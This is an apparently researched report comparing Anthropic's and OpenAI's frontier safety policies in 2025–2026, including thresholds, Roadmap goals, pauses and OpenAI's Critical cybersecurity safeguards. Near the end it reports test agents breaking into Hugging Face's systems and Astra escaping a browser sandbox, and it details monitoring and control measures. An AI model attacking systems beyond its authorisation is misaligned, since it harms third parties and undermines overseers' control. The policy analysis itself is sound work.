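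Anthropic put its detailed plans in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The policy requires the company to maintain and publish a Roadmap, but describes its contents as "public goals" rather than hard commitments. Anthropic will report openly on its progress and may change the goals. It says it will strive not to lower a goal simply because it could not meet it.

Many of the goals have dates. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they include world-class internal red-teaming by 1 January 2027 and a broad improvement in security by 1 July 2027. Anthropic thought automated research might arrive as early as the beginning of 2027. The security improvement could therefore come months after automated research, a threshold at which the old policy required Anthropic to be able to stop attacks by states.

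The goals also vary in difficulty. One was to launch the moonshot security projects. On 2 April 2026, about five weeks after setting this goal, Anthropic reported that it had met it. It then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Outsiders can check whether a company has launched a project more easily than whether the company is "highly protected", but they learn less about its security from the launch.

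### Why Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards in advance

Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which mitigations future models would need. An appendix added that Anthropic had found lists of controls "overly rigid" for this purpose. It had little experience to support that finding, because it replaced most of the ASL-3 list in October 2024, before having to apply the list to any model, and never wrote one for ASL-4.

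Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued more narrowly in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that lists make sense where people understand well what should be on them. He considered this at least moderately true of ASL-3, but thought much less could usefully be said about higher levels. If a government asked him what to require, he would propose something like the US Food and Drug Administration's system, in which developers choose how to show that their product is safe. This is a reasonable model for safety arguments, but the FDA decides whether the evidence is good enough, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision about the company's own models.

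Another reason was that a single company might be unable to protect its models against states. In March 2025, Anthropic had described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Eleven months later, it wrote that the strongest ones might prove impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's verdict on SL5. But RAND did not call SL4 impossible, and GovAI treats SL4 as the equivalent of the old ASL-4 security standard. The old policy did not require SL5, though SL5 was still relevant because Anthropic had expected that AI R&D-5 might need more than ASL-4.

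Karnofsky's argument depends on how soon Anthropic's models might cross the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of this happening within two years. He saw no plausible way to defend against attacks by states by then unless Anthropic paused development, possibly for years, or deployed its models only in very limited settings. He did not think it should do either unilaterally. He admitted that he had long doubted that security against states was possible on a short timeline. When he first promoted these policies, he had assumed that companies would object to goals they could not achieve, and that agreeing on the aim was still a useful start.

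In the comments, Habryka, who had challenged Anthropic over its cloud partners, said he had warned the company's employees that security against state attackers was unachievable. By his account, they replied that Anthropic was on track to achieve it and would pause if it failed. If this is right, some of them were overconfident about a problem outsiders had already pointed out.

Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that would be easy to satisfy. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and preferred to admit the difficulty before its models reached those levels.

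### How preparing for ASL-4 distorted incentives

According to Karnofsky, the undefined higher levels were already doing harm. Staff had an urgent and fairly clear task under ASL-3, but the goals for ASL-4 were "daunting and abstract". The company could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security step by step and hope that the requirements did not apply soon.

The old policy also put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, because the company would have to slow down or pause if it declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgments as a result. His account of the pressure is more credible because it is awkward for an employee to admit, but it also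 supports the change he wanted.

He concluded that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He wrote that a runner gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. He had also considered publishing the Roadmap while keeping the old policy, but thought this would give staff two incompatible plans to follow.

Anthropic could have fixed some of these problems more simply. Staff found ASL-4 abstract partly because the company had never written it down. It could have set intermediate steps, for example by setting a date for each of the SL4 measures that took longest to build. That would have given staff something to work on, but the threat of a pause would still have put pressure on risk assessments.

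### Criticism and replies

Mowshowitz objected mainly to Anthropic judging whether its own arguments are strong. He wrote that a company that only has to convince itself can always do so when enough is at stake. In his view, the numbered levels were meant to make Anthropic keep its promises even after this became difficult, or else admit that it had not. He also complained that nothing in the new policy stops a release. If Anthropic deploys a significantly more capable model, it has to publish a discussion of how the model changes its latest Risk Report, but it can deploy the model whatever the discussion concludes.

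He considered the safeguards for automated research irrelevant to his main worry, which is AI that improves itself faster than people can check it. The safeguards deal with theft, misuse and bad tendencies that testers can find in advance. He also argued that if the recommendations describe what it takes to be safe, a company that does less is not safe enough by its own standard. Anthropic partly accepts this point, since it has promised that its Risk Reports will address the gaps between its practice and its recommendations.

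Karnofsky rejected the aim behind Bowman's LeCun test, which was that a policy should try to force good behaviour even from a company where nobody cares about safety. He thought people understand the risks too poorly to write such strict rules without making them harmfully rigid. He hoped that outsiders would compare companies' actual reports and roadmaps, and that weak ones would embarrass the companies that published them. He also expected Anthropic to be more candid about risk when no finding could trigger a pause, and Mowshowitz agreed this was likely.

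Other employees were more apologetic. In the first of his two posts, Mowshowitz quotes Bowman as saying that Anthropic had misjudged how the political environment would develop, though he thought the new commitments still had "some heft". Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, considered version 3.0 a substantial improvement and the original approach a bad way to set safety policy. But he conceded that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had made the early commitments sound far more ironclad than they were and deserved criticism for it.

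GovAI's analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, initially disliked the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They said that Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it might lower if competitors did not match it, and now starts from a lower standard that it will raise mainly if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. They preferred this to commitments that the company would not keep, and thought the Roadmap was a real gain because Anthropic had never defined ASL-4 or explained how it would get there.

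They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggested that it commit a minimum amount of staff or money to the Roadmap, or require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. Anthropic could do either without predicting which controls a future model will need, so its argument about specifying safeguards in detail in advance does not apply to these commitments.

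Chris Painter of METR welcomed the public roadmaps and reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old policy included such a moment even though it had not yet defined the ASL-4 standard, because it required Anthropic to stop and write that standard before training a model that needed it.

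## What did the rewritten policy require when thresholds were reached in 2026?

Anthropic amended version 3.0 of its policy four times between April and July 2026. On 10 November it disclosed that it had reached the highest of the new thresholds, the one for automated research. Three weeks later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back new models, which the policy did not require.

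### Four amendments

None of the four amendments changed the safeguards. Three changed a threshold, and all four changed procedures.

| Version | Thresholds | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Clarified what counts as doubling the pace of AI progress | Use of staff feedback on Risk Reports; a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 (29 April) | No change | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews, approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings |
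| 3.3 (26 May) | Rewrote the novel weapons threshold | When Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Narrowed the automated research threshold | Who sees unredacted Risk Reports; how recent their contents must be; disclosure of redactions |

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article about the November disclosure, Zinner (2026) still treated version 3.4 as the current policy on 12 November.

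Anthropic soon had to apply the new wording, because each Risk Report must discuss whether the company has crossed a threshold. The August report apparently covered the situation as of 15 July, the date METR used in its review. That date was seven weeks after the May amendment and one week after the July one.

### The novel weapons threshold

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model reached this threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May, a model reaches it only if it can replace the scarce specialists whose knowledge is the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

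Footnotes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explain this by describing a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The model would let this team do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, which would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The potential damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

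Anthropic therefore changed the threshold to require more capability from the model but less potential damage from the weapon. A model that halves the time an expert team needs to make a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but cannot stand in for a missing specialist, would probably have crossed the April threshold but does not cross the May one. A model that can stand in for the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, crosses only the May threshold. On balance, the amendment probably delays the crossing, because a model can usually help with a task well before it can replace an expert at it.

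The May wording also sets a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This is an improvement because if Anthropic compared each model with the one before, small gains could add up to a very dangerous capability without any single model seeming to cross the threshold.

A later threshold postpones the safeguards attached to it, here mainly the extension of ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use. Anthropic explained the amendment only as a way to "better track the threat model of concern". In the 19 October version of its Roadmap, Anthropic still promised these safeguards at a threshold worded much like the April one, so it had published two different triggers for them.

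### The automated research threshold

A company reaches the automated research threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

Readers had pointed out that "doubling" in version 3.0 could refer either to the progress of AI or to the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant progress. In its example, computing power and methods each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in the same time. This is the more demanding reading, since researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make progress twice as fast.

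In July, Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach with version 3.4. The April version compared the pace of progress with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also compares it with the fastest pace Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

Suppose progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace, but AI tools restore it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without them, which satisfies the April comparison, but no faster than before, which fails the July one. Anthropic argued that the trend might then just be continuing, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up its own development more and more. It admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

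The timing resembles that of the insider amendment in May 2025. By Zinner's account, METR calculated from the unredacted August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Because the figure was so close to two, the threshold's wording could determine whether Anthropic had crossed it. But Anthropic had less to gain than in 2025, because crossing the threshold would not have prevented it from releasing a model. Four months later, it declared that it had met the stricter version.

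### The November finding

Anthropic disclosed the finding in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Zinner compared three versions of the passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

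The day before the last filing, Anthropic had published a system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged, with some uncertainty, not to meet the threshold. The filing and the system card are compatible because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

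Acting on expectations is sensible here, because by the time tests show that models are improving faster, the research behind them is months old and safeguards that take years to build are already late. But outsiders have little information with which to check those expectations. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster.

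### What the threshold required

The policy attaches five company plans to this threshold. Anthropic had finished some of them by the autumn.

| Company plan | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Moonshot" research into unconventional security | Two prototypes built, one without matching physical security |
| Central logs of critical AI development, searched by AI for threats | Unfinished; target date 1 January 2027 |
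| Systematic assessments of the models' alignment | In regular use, but Anthropic had retired the related Roadmap goal |
| In-house red-teaming better than the bug bounty | Achieved for the biological weapons classifiers |
| Risk Reports with outside review | August report published; METR reviewed its section on automated research |

The policy itself sets no deadlines for the plans, and Anthropic may continue to train and release models before it completes them. In the Roadmap, Anthropic expected to have met most of its goals by the time AI could automate research.

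The demanding safeguards, such as security near SL4 and protection against insiders with the highest access, are only recommendations to the industry. Anthropic said in August that no frontier developer could stop sophisticated insiders, so it was not meeting all of these recommendations itself.

Anthropic committed to delay its work in two situations, both set out in an appendix. The first applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then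 at least match their overall safety.

Neither commitment seems to have applied in November. Amodei wrote that month that the leading US companies were "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence of a lasting lead. If no developer could stop sophisticated insiders, Anthropic's competitors could not all show that they had contained the risk.

### Holding back new models

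On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and limited internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

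Some news reports merged the first two steps. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) presented the six weeks as a delay in releasing an existing model. But in the essay passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the six weeks apply to pretraining. The pause on releases has no fixed end date and depends on improving the classifiers.

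Amodei said that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The main aims were to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He denied that an actual or suspected incident had caused the delay, and said that Anthropic might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Amodei called these steps by Anthropic "voluntary and unilateral", and the text of the policy supports that description. In the most relevant passage, which Anthropic had clarified in version 3.1, the company said it would "strongly consider" pausing even where its commitments did not require it. The threshold finding may have influenced the decision, since it came in the same month, but it did not oblige the company to stop anything.

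Version 2.2, by contrast, would have prohibited training a model at this threshold without security against states, and Karnofsky thought achieving that security might require a pause of years. Six weeks of work may make the weights considerably safer, but nobody had suggested it would meet the old requirement.

Still, Anthropic did more than some observers expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the prospectus that the company would embed outside evaluators but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

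The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Its model gave a median of two to three days, which the group thought was slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

The group expected more from another of Amodei's measures. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The group estimated that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

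These estimates measure how much the delay slows AI down, but Amodei said the purpose was to give security and alignment work time to catch up. A six-week delay could do that without postponing dangerous capabilities much, but only if the work succeeds. The estimates are a better guide to whether society gains time to prepare, and by that measure the pretraining delay achieves almost nothing.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, or whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a pretence. Investors did not seem worried about the cost. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news.

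### Have public goals forced work?

Anthropic hoped that publishing its goals would push the company the way the ASL-3 requirement had. By 19 October 2026, it had closed seven of its Roadmap goals. It recorded six as achieved or broadly achieved, retired one, and described none as missed.

The clearest success was in-house red-teaming, which Anthropic finished more than two months early. It built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and compared the results with those of its bug bounty. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It took one to two days, while the bounty had taken weeks or months. Because the goal was to outperform the bounty, Anthropic could not easily claim success without achieving something. However, the result covers only biology, and Anthropic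 graded it itself.

The record on security is weaker. One moonshot project was a mock research environment with extreme security. On 5 May, ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic postponed that phase to 30 September to concentrate on a broader effort to harden its systems. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

In October, the company reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal. It had built prototypes and tested how much the restrictions would slow its researchers, but had not concentrated on corresponding physical security. These prototypes are useful preparation, but they give little evidence that the company could keep out a state attacker. The other moonshot produced a working method for checking that a model's answers come from a specific set of weights, which could help detect tampering.

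The broader hardening effort may matter more, and prioritizing it may well have been right. Its target date is 1 July 2027, nearly eight months after Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold.

The alignment goal was due on 1 October. Anthropic had promised to test its methods on intentionally misaligned models and to check its training data against its published principles for Claude. It ran the tests less extensively than it had intended. The data checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so it stopped running them routinely. On 19 October it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. It was sensible to drop a redundant check, which a rigid requirement might have kept going. But retiring the goal left the Roadmap without a dated alignment goal three weeks before the threshold finding.

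ASL-3 was so effective because Anthropic could not release a model that needed the safeguards until it had them. The Roadmap goals don't have this condition. If one slips, the company has to explain the change on a web page, which may embarrass it, but other departments can carry on as before. In May, Anthropic decided against setting a new goal on data retention because it thought other internal processes would push the work forward well enough.

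The November pause on releases is closer to ASL-3 because it again made the company's product releases depend on its classifiers. The policy requires only that the classifiers be at least as robust as those of May 2025. Amodei applied a stricter test, the standard "that we believe more capable models require", and the policy leaves Anthropic to decide when its classifiers have met it.

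## How did OpenAI and Google DeepMind define safeguards, and what happened at their thresholds?

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. In 2025 OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that reached the highest capability level in its framework until it had specified the safeguards for that level. It had not published those safeguards by August 2026, when tests suggested it might already have such a model.

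### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels of risk, from low to critical, for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would score each model with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

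For example, a model that could help someone with basic training make a biological weapon counted as high risk. OpenAI could release it once safeguards had reduced the risk to medium, where it would help only people who were already experts.

This was an outcome standard with a pass mark, which Anthropic's deployment standard lacked. OpenAI planned to get the second score by running the same capability tests on the protected model, and it meant to simulate the worst known case. But a model that refuses test questions may still answer them after a jailbreak that nobody has tried yet. OpenAI also listed restricting a release to trusted users as a possible safeguard, which changes who can use a model but not its test results. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the method and called it "flawed".

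OpenAI committed to strengthening its security defences by the time a model reached high risk, measured without safeguards, to prevent anyone from bypassing the safeguards by stealing the model. It said this "might require" limiting access to a list of named people, running the model only in restricted environments, and giving information security a higher priority. Its own security team would decide what was enough. OpenAI did not list the attackers it had to stop, though in an example about a highly persuasive model it expected them to include foreign disinformation groups.

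OpenAI was stricter about critical risk. By the time a model in development reached the critical level, OpenAI had to have safeguards that brought the risk back down to high. It also needed "dependable evidence" that the model would not start critical-level tasks without explicit instructions. Only work that improved safety could continue in the meantime.

One of OpenAI's worked examples resembles what happened in 2026. Staff forecast that a model in training will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training on the basis of that forecast alone, and continues development only after safeguards are in place and an outside auditor confirms that they work.

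### The April 2025 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the top two levels and applied them to capabilities instead of risk scores. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics.

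Each area has its own required safeguards at High.

| Area | A model reaches High if it can | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Help people with basic training create known threats | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations | Security controls; protection against misuse for external release; protection against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use |
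| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Security controls |

OpenAI must now argue that its safeguards against misuse and misalignment "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff first list the plausible ways a planned release could lead to such harm. For each one, they then choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a threshold it has to meet. The results go into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk.

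In a report on misuse, OpenAI may argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch those who do before they cause too much harm, or that the people with access can be trusted. An appendix suggests tests for each claim, such as measuring how long the company takes to fix a new jailbreak or how many accounts a tester can open undetected. OpenAI described these tests as illustrations, not a definitive checklist, and gave no figures that a safeguard must reach.

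The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides and may accept the remaining risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new text clearly better than the old, partly because OpenAI now addressed misaligned models used inside the company. But it objected that the passages on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is sound, because the change made violations harder to prove. Releasing a model that still scored high with its safeguards on would have clearly breached the 2023 rules. Under the 2025 rules, an outsider could show that OpenAI had skipped a report or a whole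 class of safeguards, but not that it had accepted too little assurance.

OpenAI changed its security requirements in the opposite direction. It replaced an aim and a few possible measures with a list of controls under six headings, and said it would require them for High models. An auditor could check many of these controls, including multi-factor authentication, security staff on call around the clock, and approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure. Others are looser, such as the provision that access to models "may require additional approvals".

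OpenAI's list of practices is meant to protect against "external and internal adversaries", but OpenAI did not specify how capable those adversaries were or refer to RAND's security levels. It therefore had no rule like Anthropic's on insiders that it could narrow. OpenAI promised only to follow certain practices, so if an engineer stole the weights despite them, the theft alone would not show that OpenAI had broken its framework.

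### What OpenAI promised for Critical

OpenAI specified no safeguards for Critical capability in April 2025. It gave itself nearly the same instruction in all three areas, which was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability.

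This commitment resembles Anthropic's promise, made two weeks earlier, to describe the safeguards for each higher threshold before training a model that reached it. Both companies could put off writing the standard until they were about to need it. A company loses money every day that its best model is on hold, which makes the commitment look strong but also means the company would be under pressure to finish the standard quickly.

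The halt also ends when OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which takes less time than building them. A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a specification alone would not be enough to continue, but OpenAI again judges what is sufficient. OpenAI also dropped the 2023 version's exception for safety work and its requirement for dependable evidence about the model's alignment.

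OpenAI made its rules stricter in one respect, by lowering a threshold for the critical level in cybersecurity. In 2023, one way for a model to reach that level was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help, which no model could realistically have done. Since 2025, a model has only had to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model also reaches the critical level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal.

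### The first models at High

OpenAI first applied its High safeguards in biology. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company described its preparations in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and, as a precaution, treated it as High. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. It still treated its biology rating as precautionary in September 2026.

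On 5 February 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced on social media the company's first High rating in cybersecurity, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. The rating was for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model designed for programming. A month later, OpenAI extended the safeguards to GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

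OpenAI's defences for biology and cybersecurity have much in common. By 2026 it trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and used a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about either subject and a slower model reads them and blocks dangerous answers. It could restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and it ran programmes that gave vetted researchers more freedom. These defences are close to the system Anthropic built for ASL-3, although OpenAI started from a much less specific deployment standard. The companies' shared threat and similar tools probably influenced the design more than the wording of either policy did.

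### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. These were safeguards against a misaligned model, which OpenAI requires at the High capability threshold only for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It said it did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

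The disputed phrase, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", appears in the column of OpenAI's table that describes the risk. OpenAI explains there that a model with both abilities might get around the company's own sandboxes and monitoring. The next column lists protection against misalignment as a required safeguard, without that condition.

The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the requirement itself better. Another table in the framework also supports it. Under long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists as a "potential response" that any model with High or Critical capability in any tracked area should have a safeguards report on misalignment. If a High rating alone calls for a report, a model's lack of autonomy would not excuse OpenAI from writing one. But "potential" leaves some doubt about whether this was a rule.

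OpenAI's reading fits the requirement's purpose better. A model that cannot act for long without direction is unlikely to defeat its developer's defences, so it makes sense to require less protection against it. But the framework already allowed for this argument by listing "lack of autonomous capability" as the first of five claims that OpenAI may use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. OpenAI could have applied the requirement to GPT-5.3-Codex and met it by publishing evidence that the model lacked autonomy.

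Such evidence would have been hard to produce. OpenAI had put long-range autonomy on its list of research subjects, which it said either needed more work before they could be measured rigorously or did not directly cause harm. As OpenAI read the requirement, it depended on a test that the company had not yet fully developed.

The complaint is also weakened by the framework's wording, which requires protection against misalignment for large-scale use inside OpenAI but does not mention release to customers in that requirement. The release alone was therefore not a breach. For a breach, OpenAI would also have had to use the model widely itself, which is likely for a programming model.

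Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI had an incident of the kind these safeguards are meant to prevent. During a test of their hacking skills, agents based on another, unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The incident shows that the question of which internal work needed protection mattered in practice, but it does not settle the dispute, because it involved a different model and happened during a test rather than large-scale internal use.

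### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's next frontier model, Astra, was not involved in the break-in. On 6 August 2026, staff reviewing Astra's latest test results concluded that they could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this the next day. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

| Date (2026) | Finding or announcement | Work on Astra and its successors |
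|---|---|---|
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Some frontier training stops for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical; lists new controls | Work that does not meet the controls stops |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes its new security and monitoring rules | Some work continues, many tasks are paused, and the largest planned run is on hold |
| 28 August | No announcement | The large training run restarts |
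| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the Critical rating and sets out the safeguards | Some smaller experimental runs are still on hold |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model | Vetted testers get the advanced hacking abilities first |

The rating rests mainly on tests in which OpenAI's experts watched the model but gave it no ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

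Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used this to argue for a rating below Critical, but did not. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that its own tests supported the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

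### What the Critical safeguards require

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two dangers that the safeguards must cover, both during development and before release. The first is that malicious users get Astra to attack well-protected systems, which the safeguards must "robustly prevent". The second is that the model carries out an unauthorised attack by itself. To guard against this, OpenAI wants a very high standard of alignment, backed by monitoring that can quickly detect and stop harmful actions.

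These are broad outcomes, but OpenAI described some measures in detail. Any program that runs code written by a model must be isolated from the rest of the company's systems. Breaking into one such program must not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also encrypts saved copies of Astra and tests each model's alignment before staff can use it.

The monitoring rules are the most exact. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If a critical security boundary seems to have failed, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Monitoring uses roughly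 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

An auditor could check these times against the company's records, which nobody could do with "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI wrote its most testable safeguards after an incident showed what could go wrong, which supports the argument that developers cannot write good control lists years ahead. But in April 2025 OpenAI had already listed sandboxes, limits on internet access, and AI monitors that watch agents as possible safeguards against a misaligned model. It could have made them mandatory for all internal work with High models, which might have prevented the break-in.

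The security standard remains vague. The system card mentions access controls, limits on data leaving the company's networks, and an insider-risk programme. As in 2025, OpenAI does not say which thieves these measures should stop. The only differences it gives between Critical and High security are encryption and tighter access for copies of Astra.

### Did development stop?

OpenAI stopped any work with Astra that did not meet the new controls, and on 18 August a significant number of tasks were still on hold. It wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays". But some training and testing continued throughout. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident and came before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about Critical capability.

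Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the promise took effect. If it applied only from 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the rating, the company did not have to halt, because it set out the safeguards the same day. There is some support for this reading in the text, which commits OpenAI to starting work on safeguards, not to stopping development, when a model only appears likely to cross a threshold.

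If the promise applied from 7 August, OpenAI had to stop developing Astra until it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the controls it listed that day were the specification, but the list was short and general, with items such as "restricted network and tool access". On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the previous weeks, so at least some of them were probably unfinished on 7 August.

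Anthropic's May 2025 policy would have removed most of this uncertainty, because it treated a model as over the threshold once the company could not rule out that it was. OpenAI's 2023 worked example was even stricter, because a forecast was enough to stop training. By 2026 OpenAI had no equivalent rule. It probably complied with the wording of its framework, but only because a few lines written overnight can count as "specified" safeguards.

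OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but it did not. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the document, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. When the company confirmed the rating two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It also proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

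OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges the company's safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release. The new framework may be organised the same way. Until OpenAI publishes it, the Critical safeguards exist only in announcements and in the system card for one family of models, so the company could change them for its next model without amending any policy.

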